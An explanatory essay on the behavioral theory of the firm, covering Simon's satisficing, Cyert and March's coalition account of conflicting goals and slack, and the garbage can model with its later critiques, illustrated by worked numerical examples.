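# The behavioral theory of the firm and the evidence on inconsistent decisions in organizations

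## What consistent choice means, and why a firm might lack it

The behavioral theory of the firm is an account of how companies make decisions, named after *A Behavioral Theory of the Firm*, a 1963 book by the economist Richard Cyert and the political scientist James March. Most economists of the time treated a company as if it were one person who wants profit and knows how to get it. Cyert and March looked at the people inside, whose aims differ, and at the habits and shortcuts they rely on at work. On their account, a company has no single fixed goal, and its decisions in one department or year may not fit its decisions in another.

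Researchers have since tested that last claim with simulations, case studies, company records and laboratory experiments. To judge the results, we need a clear definition of consistent decisions.

This also matters to people who study artificial intelligence, because a firm is a composite system, meaning a capable system made of parts that also make decisions. Some arguments about advanced AI assume that a sufficiently capable system will behave as if it pursued one consistent goal. Companies are a good place to check whether capability and consistency go together, because a company can design an aircraft that none of its employees could design alone.

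### Three tests

A decision-maker chooses coherently when one fixed set of preferences accounts for all its choices, regardless of how the options are worded, the order in which they come up or who decides. A firm "prefers" an option here only in the sense that its people end up approving it. Coherent choice passes three tests.

A firm's preferences are consistent only if they never run in a circle. Suppose a company is looking for an office. Its managers prefer Harbour House to Market Square because the rent is lower, Market Square to Station Road because the location is better, and Station Road to Harbour House because there is more room. Each comparison is sensible, but no ranking of the three offices fits them all. A ranking makes a single scale of value possible. If a firm can compare every pair of offices on a list, and the comparisons never run in a circle, then anyone can score each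 office by counting how many others it beats or ties with, and the firm's choices will follow the scores. No scores can fit the managers' preferences in this example, because Harbour House would have to score higher than itself.

A firm that chooses consistently makes the same decision however its options are described. A board is inconsistent if it approves a new product line when told there is a 70 per cent chance of breaking even within two years, but would have rejected it if told there was a 30 per cent chance of still losing money after two years, since both descriptions give the same information.

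Consistent choice also requires that decisions not change over time without good reason. For example, a purchasing manager might turn down a software contract at £40,000 a year in March, and the company might sign the same contract at the same price in May. These choices are consistent if a rival supplier went bankrupt in April, but not if the company signed only because the manager was on holiday and her deputy decided instead.

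Both the board and the software buyer show a preference reversal, meaning that they prefer A to B under one way of asking or at one moment, and B to A under another, though nothing relevant has changed. An outsider who sees the two software decisions but doesn't know about the bankruptcy will count a reversal where there was none. Someone defending the company can always find some difference between March and May and call it relevant, and if that is allowed, no company will ever fail a test of consistency. The test is therefore useful only if the investigator decides beforehand which changes count as relevant. Consistent preferences also don't have to be good ones, so a company that always buys red vans, at any price, passes the test.

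The standard argument against cyclic preferences is the money pump. Suppose the office-hunting company has a lease on Harbour House and would pay £1,000 to move to any office it likes better. A broker offers Station Road in exchange, and the company pays because it prefers Station Road to Harbour House. It pays again to move to Market Square, and a third time to move back to Harbour House. It is now in its old office and £3,000 poorer, and the broker can start over. The argument depends on the company judging each swap on its own and continuing to miss the pattern. A real firm might not do this, and most finance directors would notice. But a firm can lose money in a similar way without a broker. If it moves its purchasing from the regions to head office and then back again, for no new reason, it pays for two reorganisations and ends where it began.

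A firm can choose inconsistently even when each manager's preferences are consistent. Suppose three managers rank three offices from best to worst. The first ranks them Harbour, Market, Station; the second Market, Station, Harbour; and the third Station, Harbour, Market. Majority votes will then favour Harbour over Market, Market over Station and Station over Harbour, each by two to one.

### The firm as one person

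The textbook firm cannot have this problem. It chooses the output q that maximizes profit, R(q) − C(q), where R is revenue and C is cost. At that output, under the usual conditions, one more unit would add as much to cost as to revenue. The firm passes all three tests because it ranks every option by one number, profit, and such a ranking cannot form a cycle or depend on who reports the number.

The assumption of a unitary decision-maker treats a firm as acting like one person with one objective, which leaves very little to say about its internal workings. Simon noted in *A Behavioral Model of Rational Choice* (1955) that if one assumes full rationality, the problems of a firm's internal structure "largely disappear". He took that as a reason to doubt the assumption, since companies have internal structures and put a great deal of effort into them.

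Herbert Simon, a political scientist by training, had held his doubts for twenty years by then. In his economics Nobel lecture, *Rational Decision-Making in Business Organizations*, Simon (1978) traced them to a field study of public playgrounds in Milwaukee in 1934–5. The school board and the city's public works department ran the playgrounds jointly. The heads of the two agencies seemed to agree on what the recreation program was for, and neither seemed to be trying to expand their own power. Yet they quarrelled continually over how to split the money between upkeep and staff to supervise the children's play.

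According to Simon's economics books, the two men should have shifted money from one use to the other until the last dollar spent on each did equal good. They couldn't, because nobody had a measure of what a dollar bought in either use, and their rough ideas about it were incompatible. The public works man saw a playground as a green space in a grey city, while the recreation man saw it as a place where children played together under adult guidance. Simon called this subgoal identification. When people cannot connect the organization's overall goal to any action they can take, they judge decisions by a smaller goal that they can. Which goal they pick depends on their training and their position in the organization.

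He and his colleague Dearborn later found a trace of the same thing among business executives who read a casebook description of a company in difficulty. Those from sales and accounting mostly identified a sales problem, while those from manufacturing mostly identified a problem of internal organization. This is evidence about how executives read a case, though, and their own budgets were not at stake.

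Simon's 1947 book *Administrative Behavior* grew out of the Milwaukee puzzle. In the lecture he said that the classical model requires a decision-maker to know all the alternatives, to know or be able to compute the consequences of each, to be certain how they will value those consequences now and later, and to compare them all, however different, on a single consistent measure. People meet none of these requirements fully. They attend to a few options at a time, know little about where most of them lead, and cannot do the necessary calculations. Bounded rationality is his term for choice that is sensible within those limits.

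### Good enough

Simon said that his 1947 book had defined bounded rationality mostly as whatever falls short of omniscience. In his 1955 paper and its 1956 sequel, he proposed a mechanism, which he called satisficing. The chooser starts with an aspiration level, the result that counts as good enough. He then looks at options one at a time and takes the first that reaches that level.

Simon's procedure can save a great deal of effort. He tried it on two middle-game chess positions. Sixteen further moves, eight by each player, allow about 10²⁴ legal continuations. He estimated that a player who looked only for a clearly winning line, and dropped a candidate move on finding a good reply for the opponent, had fewer than a hundred to examine. The estimate is rough and comes from only two positions, but the difference is so large that precision hardly matters.

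A company choosing a warehouse shows what the saving costs. Five sites are on the market, and apart from the rent they are much alike:

| Site | Annual rent |
|---|---|
| Northgate | £112,000 |
| Dock Street | £97,000 |
| Mill Lane | £84,000 |
| Station Yard | £105,000 |
| Quayside | £91,000 |

A maximizer visits all five and takes Mill Lane, whatever order they are listed in. A satisficer whose aspiration level is "no more than £100,000" starts at the top of the list, rejects Northgate, and signs for Dock Street. If the agent had printed the list from the bottom up, the satisficer would have signed for Quayside after one visit. If Mill Lane had been printed first, the satisficer would have chosen it too.

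Which of them did better depends on the cost of each visit and the length of the lease. If a visit costs £5,000 and the lease runs for one year, the satisficer who stopped at Dock Street spends £107,000 and the maximizer spends £109,000. On a five-year lease, the maximizer spends £50,000 less than the satisficer.

One might reply that a clever satisficer would choose the best acceptance threshold. Simon worked out how in an appendix about a man selling a house, who must accept or refuse each day's offers before he sees the next day's. Today's acceptance price should equal what the seller can expect to get if he refuses today and acts optimally from tomorrow on. He can calculate it by working backwards from the last day. Suppose there are three days, with one offer a day, equally likely to be $12,000, $15,000 or $18,000. On the third day he must take whatever he is offered, which averages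 $15,000. On the second day he should therefore refuse anything under $15,000, which raises the average he can expect from that point to $16,000. On the first day he should hold out for at least $16,000, which means accepting only an offer of $18,000.

The calculation is easy given the odds, but no seller has them. Simon remarked that the method needs virtually complete information about the distribution of offers in every later period. Instead, a person starts with a high price, watches what offers come in, and adjusts the price. Aspiration levels in general behave this way, rising when good options are easy to find and falling when they are scarce. Simon thought it possible that in the long run these adjustments lead to the same choices as full optimization that accounts for search costs, but he did not claim to have shown it.

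Satisficing can be a sensible rule that saves effort and still produce inconsistent choices, so a preference reversal in a company's records is not by itself evidence that anybody made a mistake. The warehouse company signed for Dock Street when the sites were listed in one order and for Quayside when they were listed in another, though both were available each time. Anyone who saw only the two contracts would record a reversal. The managers are not really indifferent between the two sites, because they would surely take the cheaper one if they compared them side by side. If they were indifferent among all sites under £100,000, the order of the list would only break a tie, and no broker could profit by selling them repeated swaps, because a firm content with Dock Street wouldn't pay to move to Quayside. Their threshold can also change. After a run of cheap sites they may want £90,000 or less,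 and so refuse in June the Dock Street lease that they would have signed in January.

The problem is worse when a firm has several goals. Simon gave each goal its own standard, so a warehouse is satisfactory if the rent is low enough, there are enough loading bays and the motorway is near enough. Nobody then has to decide how many pounds a loading bay is worth, which is the kind of question the two Milwaukee agencies could not answer. He applied the same rule to a group, with one standard for each member. But if no site meets every standard, somebody has to lower one, and the rule does not determine whose, so the choice may well depend on who is present.

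### Does it matter what happens inside?

Many economists were willing to accept most of this without changing their approach. Milton Friedman had argued in 1953 that the only way to judge whether a theory is realistic enough is to see whether it predicts well enough for the purpose at hand. By this reasoning, as long as prices and quantities are roughly what they would be if firms maximized profit, economists can leave the study of confused decision-making inside firms to others.

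Simon observed that economists who insist that businessmen maximize become satisficers when they evaluate their own theories. He also argued that the aggregate facts do not favor maximization. Demand curves slope downward, as the theory requires, but the economist Gary Becker, who supported the theory, had shown that they would also do so under a wide variety of irrational decision rules, because a higher price shrinks what people can afford. The pay of top executives rises with the logarithm of company size. A profit-maximizing model can reproduce that only with special assumptions about how managerial talent is distributed. Simon's explanation needed only the custom that a manager earns a certain multiple of what his immediate subordinates earn, because the number of management layers grows with the logarithm of the headcount.

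The inventor of the rival theory chose these examples, and he conceded that a conclusive case would need a much longer review. He also allowed that the classical theory might be patched up well enough for stable economies close to competitive equilibrium. His point about method is harder to dismiss. The claim that firms maximize is a claim about how they make decisions, and researchers can observe those decisions directly. Evidence that demand slopes downward doesn't show whether a firm would choose the same warehouse twice.

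### The Carnegie group

Simon, March and Cyert did much of this watching at the Graduate School of Industrial Administration of the Carnegie Institute of Technology in Pittsburgh, now Carnegie Mellon University. According to Augier's *Behavioral theory of the firm* (2013), the school was small, the Ford Foundation was funding a new "behavioral science", and few of the staff shared a discipline, so most collaborations crossed disciplines. Augier's *Cyert, March, and the Carnegie School* describes the behavioral researchers as part of a larger circle that included economists such as Franco Modigliani and John Muth, and whose members admired the idea of rationality to quite different degrees.

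March and Simon's *Organizations* (1958), written with Harold Guetzkow's help, began as an inventory of what sociologists, economists, political scientists and psychologists had found out about organizations. Its own contribution was to extend Simon's account of the limits on decision-making from individuals to organizations. March and Simon argued that organizations are structured as they are because their members can handle only simplified models of their problems. Like satisficing, dividing work among specialists and giving each a tangible subgoal makes otherwise unmanageable decisions manageable. The Milwaukee quarrel therefore looks more like a by-product of sensible organization than a failure of two administrators.

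*Organizations* has at least a chapter on conflict of interest, which became central to the book Cyert and March were preparing at the same time.

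## The firm as a coalition with unsettled goals

March published the core of the argument in 1962 in "The Business Firm as a Political Coalition", and he and Cyert built it into *A Behavioral Theory of the Firm* a year later. They started by asking what it means for a company's employees, board and banks to have a goal together. Cyert and March wrote that "People (i.e., individuals) have goals; collectivities of people do not." They then had to explain why firms nevertheless behave roughly as if they had goals, and what those goals look like when they come out of bargaining among people who want different things.

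### Who belongs and what keeps them in

Cyert and March described the firm as a coalition of managers, workers, owners, suppliers, customers and others, including regulators and tax collectors. Its members want different things, and the firm must meet their demands well enough to keep them in. Most can withdraw something the firm needs. For example, an engineer can resign, a supplier can refuse credit and a shareholder can sell. They stay as long as what they get seems worth more than what they put in, an idea that goes back to Chester Barnard, a telephone executive who wrote on management in the 1930s.

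March thought that neither wages nor a shared purpose could give a firm's members a single goal. Economists reasoned that the owner wants profit and pays everyone else to pursue it, so the workers' own wishes stop mattering once they accept the wage. Other writers supposed that members come to share a purpose, such as building the safest aeroplanes in the world. Gibbons (2019), in *March-ing Towards Organizational Economics*, quotes March's description of the executive as a "political broker", who cannot end conflict by paying people and getting them to agree on some higher goal.

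Money settles fewer disagreements within a firm than the economists assumed, because people also want things from the firm that are hard to buy. Cyert and March used the term side payment for whatever a member receives in return for support, including money, authority, personal treatment or a say in policy. Game theorists had also studied side payments, but mostly as ways of dividing a fixed sum. One such way is the Shapley value, named after the mathematician Lloyd Shapley, which gives each member the average of what he would add over every order in which the members might join. Suppose an engineer could earn 2 alone, a saleswoman could earn 4 alone, and together they could earn 12. The engineer adds 2 if he joins first and 8 if he joins second, so he gets 5. The saleswoman adds 4 if she joins first and 10 if she joins second, so she gets 7.

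This works only if the total stays at 12 whatever the two of them promise each other. But the engineer may care less about his 5 than about a promise that the company will keep making its own motors, and if he gets that promise, the total may change to 10 or 14. Cyert and March thought that many side payments were policy commitments of this kind, and that a firm's goals therefore came mainly from bargaining over them.

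Gibbons, an MIT economist, explains bargaining over policy by the limits of contracts. If members of a firm could write enforceable contracts about every decision, they could choose whatever earned the most and split the proceeds. Often they cannot, so they promise each other policies in return for support. He gives the example of a business school dean who wins over a majority of the faculty by promising to favour strategy and organizations over finance and accounting. Her promise keeps the majority together and also sets the school's direction.

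### Why the goals do not add up

In Cyert and March's account, members of a coalition bargain over whatever is pressing. Budgets and job descriptions turn those bargains into standing commitments, so members don't renegotiate everything each year. If research got 6 per cent of sales last year, this year's discussion starts from 6 per cent. Members mostly respect each other's precedents because they want others to respect theirs. They revise the terms when experience shows that a target was too easy or out of reach.

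Nobody in this process has the job of checking the promise the firm made to its union in March against the one it made to its bank in October. Most members also attend only to their own concerns. A treasurer may have no opinion on the product range until it affects the overdraft, and a demand that nobody is currently pressing doesn't seem to conflict with anything. The goals that everybody agrees on tend to be vague. All sides can accept "serve the customer" because it rules out so little, but they start to disagree when somebody has to turn it into a delivery time and a price.

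Cyert and March thought five more specific goals would cover most decisions about price, output and sales. INFLIBNET's *Organisational Goals*, a course text from India's university library network, lists them as production, inventory, sales, market share and profit. The production department wants steady output. Sales staff want high sales and enough finished stock to fill any order at once. They and top management want a good market share because it shows how the firm is doing against its rivals. Shareholders and lenders want profit, and so do managers who need money for new projects. These goals easily conflict. If demand is seasonal, steady output makes stocks pile up in one half of the year and run down in the other. A price cut may raise market share but reduce profit.

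According to INFLIBNET, top management sets the five goals and reconciles them. Cyert and March were less confident in executives' ability to do this. They thought that most managers spend more time and energy managing their own coalition than dealing with the outside world. Barnard had already observed that in a good organization executives don't issue orders that people will not obey. Hierarchy still helps somewhat. According to *Content and process* (2023), a review of research on conflict in organizations, executives at headquarters have less at stake in any one unit's results, so they are readier to abandon its failures and move the money elsewhere.

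### Three ways of living with conflict

People in a firm usually live with conflicting goals without ranking them against each other, which Cyert and March called the quasi-resolution of conflict. People manage this by dividing problems among departments, settling for acceptable results and pursuing the goals one at a time.

Dividing problems leads to local rationality, in which each department solves its own part of the problem by its own goal. Simon's two administrators in Milwaukee did this when one looked after the playgrounds and the other supervised the play. Sometimes the division reduces conflict. *Content and process* recounts a study by Joseph and Wilson (2018) of Motorola, the electronics company, where headquarters and a new division saw a new technology as an opportunity and one of the older units saw it as a threat. The company ended the dispute by separating the units, and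 each then worked on its own technology, though they sought similar customers. A single decision-maker might also have backed both technologies as a hedge, but Motorola did so because its units disagreed. According to the review, separation reduces coordination problems only if the units' tasks really are separable. If two departments' decisions affect each other, each decision can be right by its department's goal and the combination can still be bad.

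Cyert and March thought that departments could work apart without constant collisions because they used acceptable-level decision rules, which is satisficing department by department. Suppose that a factory makes several products in turn and must decide how long to run each before changing over:

| Length of run | Cost per unit | Customer's wait |
|---|---|---|
| 1 week | £24 | 5 days |
| 2 weeks | £21 | 8 days |
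| 3 weeks | £19 | 12 days |
| 4 weeks | £18 | 16 days |

If each department wants the best result for itself, production will insist on four-week runs and sales on one-week runs. But if production only has to keep the cost to £21 or less, and sales only has to keep the wait to twelve days or less, runs of two or three weeks suit them both. Which of the two they use may then depend on who draws up the schedule.

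Sometimes no option meets every standard. Cyert and March thought that firms then fall back on sequential attention, dealing with conflicting goals one at a time so that nobody has to face the conflict. They compared this to politicians under pressure to go both left and right, who go left for a while and then right. A firm may keep its factory running smoothly until customers complain about late deliveries, and then rush orders through until the factory manager complains about costs.

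Researchers have since tested this idea on company records. *Content and process* points out that such work relies on the strong assumption that a firm's order of priority among its goals is stable and uncontested. A small example shows how much depends on this assumption.

### Two plans and two floors

A company can follow plan P, with high prices, or plan S, with low ones. Profit is in millions of pounds a year and market share in per cent. The floors are the aspiration levels, and someone in the coalition objects if a result falls below its floor.

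| | Profit | Market share |
|---|---|---|
| Plan P | 12 | 18 |
| Plan S | 8 | 26 |
| Floor | 10 | 22 |

The company starts with P. Profit is fine, but market share is four points too low, so the sales director gets her way and the company changes to S. Now share is fine, but profit is two million short, so the shareholders complain and the company goes back to P. If it always responds to whichever minimum it is missing, it will switch between P and S for ever. If each switch costs £1 million in new price lists, advertising and lost orders, ten switches will cost the company £10 million and leave it back at P.

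The company gives up P for S one year and S for P the next, although its managers have had the whole table all along. This is a preference reversal, and it works as a money pump even though no broker is arranging the trades.

The behaviour makes some sense. Over two years the company averages a profit of 10 and a share of 22, which meets both floors, although neither plan alone does. If switching were free, and if the shareholders and the sales director looked only at two-year averages, both would be content. But switching costs £1 million a year, which lowers average profit to 9, below the floor.

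Any fixed ranking would stop the cycle. Suppose the company values one point of market share at v million pounds of profit. Then P is worth 12 + 18v and S is worth 8 + 26v, so S is better whenever v is more than ½. The company would switch at most once. If v is exactly ½, the plans are worth the same and the company has no reason to pay for a move.

A strict order of priority would also prevent reversals. If the share floor always comes first, the company stays with S, since going back to P would break the more important floor. So if firms have stable priorities, as the research on sequential attention assumes, attending to goals one at a time need not produce reversals. Cyert and March's stronger claim, that firms live with conflicts between goals they never rank, requires priorities to shift with whoever is complaining.

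### Slack

Firms can also handle conflicting goals without ranking them, by using what Cyert and March called organizational slack, the resources beyond the minimum needed to keep the coalition together. Staff may earn a little more than needed to keep them, customers may pay a little less than they would accept, and a department may have two more people than it needs.

Slack grows in good years because income rises faster than people's demands. Suppose a firm must pay out £90 million a year to keep everyone in the coalition, and its income rises to £100 million. The other £10 million gradually goes into higher salaries, better offices and projects that nobody examines closely. If income then falls to £93 million, the firm can cut £7 million of these extras without losing anyone, though people will complain. A firm that had needed all £100 million would have had to break a promise that mattered.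 Cyert and March did not think managers build up slack deliberately as a reserve, though it serves as one.

In the example, suppose the company finds £2 million of such extras and cuts them while following plan S. Profit rises to £10 million, market share stays at 26%, and the cycle ends. Nobody has decided that market share matters more than profit, and the loss falls on the people who had the extras. The saving has to recur, however. If the £2 million came from selling the company flat, profit would fall back to £8 million the next year and the shareholders would complain again. The same cut under plan P would not have helped by itself, because P brought in too few customers and already made more than enough profit.

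The cycle also ends if either side lowers its floor. The company can stay with S if the shareholders will accept a profit of 8, or with P if the sales director will accept a share of 18.

Aspiration levels tend to fall after disappointments, so this could happen without anyone deciding it. Suppose that whenever the company misses a floor, its managers lower that floor a little before changing plans, by 1 for profit and by 2 for share. A company that starts with P then goes through these steps:

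- Under P, share is below 22, so that floor drops to 20 and the company moves to S.
- Under S, profit is below 10, so that floor drops to 9 and the company moves to P.
- Under P, share is below 20, so that floor drops to 18 and the company moves to S.
- Under S, profit is below 9, so that floor drops to 8 and the company moves to P, which now meets both floors.

It stops there after four switches. A company that starts with S also switches four times, and it ends with S. The two companies have the same plans to choose from, the same starting floors and the same habits, but they settle on different plans because they started with different ones. They may not stay with those plans, since aspiration levels rise again after success.

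Some economists see slack only as inefficiency, often in the form of managers spending the owners' money on themselves. They can agree with Cyert and March that the extras exist and still disagree about whether removing them would make the firm more profitable or make its members quarrel. It is hard to tell, because slack is measured from a minimum that nobody can see. If a manager earns £90,000 and would stay for £80,000, then £10,000 of his salary is slack, but he may not know his minimum himself until he gets another offer. The idea also risks being used to explain anything. When a firm cuts costs in a recession and nobody leaves, one can always say afterwards that it must have had slack.

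As *Content and process* points out, the theory also doesn't specify when a firm will use slack to ease conflict among its members and when it will use it for something new. Pitelis (2007), in *A Behavioral Resource-Based View of the Firm*, looked for an answer by combining Cyert and March's theory with the economist Edith Penrose's 1959 argument that firms grow because they always have some resources they are not fully using. He proposed that what a firm can do with its slack may depend on how intense the rivalry inside it is.

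### Reasonable members, unreasonable firm

The members of Cyert and March's firm want different things and have limited attention. Gibbons thinks these two problems deserve separate treatment. He reads Simon as asking why organizations are more rational than their members, and March as asking why they are less so. Gibbons thinks they can be both, but he finds March's question more useful for understanding real organizations. He restates it in a form economists can work on: "What makes an organization seem boundedly rational, even if its members are not?"

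He finds the answer in situations like the Prisoners' Dilemma, in which each person's best choice for himself leaves everyone worse off. If the members of a firm can't write contracts that cover such situations, the best arrangement open to them will fall short of what a single person with the firm's resources could do. Economists call this a second-best result.

Forecasts are a simple case. Suppose a sales manager expects to sell 1,000 heaters this winter. She loses commission if the factory makes too few, and leftover stock costs her nothing, so she asks for 1,200. The factory manager knows her incentives and cuts her figure by a sixth, back to 1,000. But once she knows about the cut, she has a reason to ask for 1,400, and he has a reason to cut further. Honesty wouldn't help her, because he would cut an honest forecast too. In the end he can't believe any exact number from her and learns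 only whether she expects a good or bad winter. As a result, the factory makes the wrong number of heaters even though both managers reason well.

Cyert and March had described both the bias in what people report and the listener's adjustment for it. Gibbons reads them as anticipating later work in economics, including a 1982 model by Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel in which people with different interests can pass each other only rough information.

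A 2015 paper by Powell, which Gibbons singles out, takes the reasoning further. If one office controls many of a firm's decisions, everybody has a reason to lobby it. The firm may therefore do better to limit the information that reaches the office, or how freely the office can respond. A company with a rule against reopening budgets mid-year will sometimes refuse a request it ought to grant, but the rule may do less harm than the lobbying it prevents. An outsider who sees the firm turn down in June what it approved in January may still call it bureaucratic or confused.

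If firms choose inconsistently because people can't attend to everything, better records and more analysts should help. If the cause is conflict, each side can also use those records to argue its case, and the firm may not become more consistent. Cyert and March's theory includes both causes, so inconsistency fits the theory whichever one is responsible. Separating them would require cases in which members' interests differ but their attention isn't stretched, or the reverse.

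Gibbons still calls himself March's student, and he describes some of what he says about March's influence as conjecture. Economists have made good progress with strategic information, but he thinks they are well behind on coalitions and that nobody has yet formally modeled even the rudiments of Cyert and March's view of management. In most economic models of organizations, the boss's decisions are simply carried out. *Reflections on Cyert and March* (2008) similarly reports that economists in several fields have adopted elements of the behavioral view, though with hesitations and qualifications.

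### Who counts as the coalition

Writers have used the word "coalition" in different senses. In Cyert and March's book it can cover everyone with a stake in the firm, including customers who have never met. Others use "dominant coalition" for the few executives who actually run the firm, or "coalition" for a handful of allies on one issue. Stevenson, Pearce and Porter (1985) criticized this loose usage in *The Concept of "Coalition" in Organization Theory and Research*. They proposed keeping the word for groups that people form deliberately, outside the official structure, to act together on some issue, and whose members know who belongs, a definition that excludes the firm as a whole.

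Cyert and March recognized part of the difficulty. They accepted that nobody can draw a coalition's boundary permanently, and suggested identifying its main members for a particular decision or a short period. That is workable, but it lets a researcher pick the members after seeing how the decision went. The narrower definition avoids this, because researchers can ask people beforehand whom they are allied with. It is also consistent with the larger claim, since customers' demands can still conflict with shareholders' whether or not the customers belong to a coalition.

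A firm might be more consistent than Cyert and March suggested if a small group is in charge. Jeffrey Pfeffer, who studied power in organizations, argued in 1981 that a dominant group tends to steer strategy towards what it does well, and that the good results then strengthen its position. Such a group could keep a firm pursuing much the same goal for years, but its hold may weaken when results are poor. *Content and process* cites Desai (2016), who argued that managers can follow their own priorities in ordinary times, but that disappointing performance brings in the board and forces them to compromise.

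The review also describes two studies by Greve and Zhang on who makes up these groups. Their 2017 study examined mergers and acquisitions by Chinese firms during the country's move towards a market economy. Advocates of state socialism and advocates of market capitalism each built coalitions inside the firms, and this affected which deals the firms made. In a 2019 study, also on acquisitions, Zhang and Greve found that decision-makers with similar past experience formed coalitions, that they could recruit neutral or undecided colleagues, and that the resulting decisions matched the experience of the group that prevailed.

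Recruitment gives a few people a lot of influence. Suppose three members of a nine-person board favour buying a competitor, two oppose it and four have no strong view. The three need only two of the four for a majority. If the undecided members tend to side with whoever speaks to them first, the outcome depends on which side contacts them first.

These results fit the claim that a firm's choice depends on who is choosing, but they don't establish it. *Content and process* describes the empirical work on coalitions as sparse. Directors also don't join boards at random. A company that already intends to buy its competitors may appoint people who have done it before, in which case the plan to buy explains why the board has that experience. A director who has been through three acquisitions may also know something that her colleagues do not. If so, the firm is acting on better information when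 she prevails. To show a true reversal, researchers would need to see two different groups in the same firm consider the same proposal with the same facts.

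## The garbage can model and its critics

The managers in Cyert and March's firm disagree, but each knows roughly what he or she wants. March later dropped that assumption. *A Garbage Can Model of Organizational Choice* (Cohen, March and Olsen, 1972) describes "organized anarchies", in which preferences and technology are unclear and participation is fluid. When preferences are unclear, people often discover the organization's preferences by looking at what it has already done. When technology is unclear, they work by trial and error and don't really know why their methods succeed or fail. Participation is fluid when people drift in and out of decisions depending on what else they have to do.

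Universities were their main example, but they thought that almost any organization is like this in part and some of the time.

In the textbook order of events, somebody notices a problem, looks for solutions, compares them and picks one. Cohen and colleagues thought that in an organized anarchy these things arrive separately, in four streams:

- Problems are whatever people inside or outside want attention for, such as pay, status, careers or a crisis in the newspapers.
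- Solutions are somebody's product, and often exist before anyone has the matching problem. A computer salesman has an answer and needs a question.
- Participants come and go, and the time they give to one decision depends on the others competing for it.
- Choice opportunities are occasions when people expect the organization to decide something, because a contract needs signing or a post needs filling.

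Cohen, March and Olsen compared an occasion for making a decision to a garbage can into which people throw whatever problems and solutions they have at the time. A meeting about a new dean may fill up with complaints about parking if people cannot raise them at any other meeting that month. In this model, the problems and solutions considered in a decision therefore depend largely on timing.

### The program

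Cohen and colleagues turned this description into a short computer program with ten participants, ten choices and twenty problems. The program runs for twenty periods. One choice and two problems enter in each of the first ten periods, in an order drawn at random beforehand.

Each participant has a fixed amount of energy per period, and each problem takes a fixed amount to solve. The program represents solutions only through a solution coefficient between 0 and 1, which sets the fraction of participants' energy that counts toward solving problems. It was 0.6 in all the reported runs, so 3.3 of the participants' combined 5.5 units were effective in each period, or 66 units over twenty periods. The twenty problems required 22, 44 or 66 units in total, depending on the load, so even the heaviest load was just manageable if nobody wasted any effort.

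An access structure lists the choices that each problem may enter, and a decision structure lists the choices that each participant may work on. Either structure can be open, so that every problem or participant has access to every choice. In a hierarchical structure, important choices are open only to important problems or people. In a specialized structure, each problem or person has access to a single choice. Cohen and colleagues also varied whether important people had more energy than others, less or the same. Three versions each of the access structure, decision structure, energy distribution and load gave them 81 kinds of organization, and they ran each with four combinations of entry orders.

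In every period the program goes through the same steps:

1. It admits the choices and problems that are due.
2. It sends each unsolved problem to the permitted choice with the smallest energy deficit, which is the energy that the problems there require minus the effective energy that people have already spent there. It uses the figures from the end of the previous period. If a problem already has a choice, the program adds the problem's own requirement to the deficit of every other choice, which makes moving less attractive.
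3. It sends each participant to the permitted choice with the smallest deficit, after allowing for what he would contribute himself.
4. It recalculates what each choice requires and adds the new effort to what people have already spent on it.
5. The organization makes every choice on which people have spent at least the required energy. The choice closes, and the problems there count as solved.

The code also gives each new choice a nominal deficit of 1.1 until problems arrive, and closes a choice at once if no problem is there.

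### Resolution, oversight and flight

An organization makes a choice by resolution when people do enough work to solve the problems attached to that choice. It makes a choice by oversight when the problems are all attached to other choices and somebody has the energy to decide quickly. It makes a choice by flight when the problems blocking the choice move to a more attractive one, so the organization can decide without solving them.

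A small faculty can do all three. It must appoint a dean and approve a timetable. The appointment comes up in period 1, along with complaints about pay and offices, and the timetable comes up in period 2, along with a complaint about parking. Two professors may work on either choice, and any complaint may go to either choice. Each professor has one unit of energy per period, and the solution coefficient is 0.5, so together they add one effective unit per period.

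Suppose that each complaint takes one unit to solve:

| Period | Dean: required / spent | Timetable: required / spent | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 / 1 | not yet open | No decision |
| 2 | 3 / 1 | 0 / 1 | Timetable approved by oversight |
| 3 | 3 / 2 | closed | No decision |
| 4 | 3 / 3 | closed | Dean appointed by resolution |

At the start of period 2, the dean's appointment has a deficit of 1 and the timetable has its nominal deficit of 1.1. The parking complaint goes to the appointment, which has the smaller deficit. The other two complaints stay there, since moving would give them a deficit of 2.1. But each professor can cut the timetable's deficit to 0.6 by joining it, so both move there. They approve the timetable, which has no complaints attached, and return to the appointment.

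Suppose that each complaint takes three units. After period 1 the dean's appointment requires 6 and has received 1, so its deficit is 5. For the complaints about pay and offices, the timetable's deficit is 1.1 plus 3, or 4.1, so they move there. The parking complaint and both professors go to the timetable as well. No complaints are left on the appointment, and the faculty appoints a dean by flight, with nobody working on it. The timetable needs nine units and gets one per period, so the professors approve it in period 10.

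### What the runs produced

On average, the organizations in the 1972 simulations made nine of their ten choices and solved fewer than eight of their twenty problems. They made only 40 per cent of their choices by resolution. Cohen and colleagues reported flight and oversight together, as the remaining 60 per cent, and they counted a choice as resolution if some of its problems left and people solved the rest. The share made by resolution depended on the load and on which choices the problems could enter:

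| Load | Open access | Hierarchical access | Specialized access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Light | 38% | 61% | 65% |
| Moderate | 4% | 27% | 60% |
| Heavy | 35% | 23% | 50% |

Specialization did best on this measure because problems with only one permitted choice cannot leave it for another, though they may wait a long time for that choice to come up. Oddly, resolution in the open column almost disappears at a moderate load and then recovers at a heavy one, even though each figure averages 36 runs.

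In organizations with a hierarchy, the important choices were the least likely to solve problems. When choices came up early, the organization made 86 per cent of the important ones by flight or oversight, against 54 per cent of the unimportant ones. Cohen and colleagues linked this to how big decisions in real organizations often seem to just happen. They also found that people and problems tended to follow each other from choice to choice, so participants would feel they were always working on the same problems without getting anywhere.

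The garbage can simulation can show that timing affects which problems a decision settles, but it can't show a preference reversal, such as an organization picking one dean in March and another in May. Each choice in the simulation is either open or made, with no alternatives to choose between, and the simulated participants' only preference is to work where a decision looks close.

### The lockstep objection

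Cohen and colleagues published their simulation code, and almost thirty years later Bendor, Moe and Shotts (2001) ran it again. In *Recycling the Garbage Can*, they found that the simulated agents moved together, and they called the simulation and the verbal theory incompatible. The theory describes people, problems and solutions that move independently and meet by chance, but in the program, agents with access to every choice compare nearly the same deficits and so tend to go to the same choice.

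Fioretti and Lomi (2008), in *An Agent-Based Representation of the Garbage Can Model of Organizational Choice*, pointed out that if all the problems leave a choice together, flight always ends in a decision that solves nothing. In the verbal theory, some problems might leave and people could then solve the rest. They added that the participants usually leave too, and the organization then makes a choice with no problems or people present, because the required energy falls to zero while the energy already spent still counts. The faculty appointed its second dean this way. Fioretti and Lomi were also troubled that the model reduced solutions to a single number.

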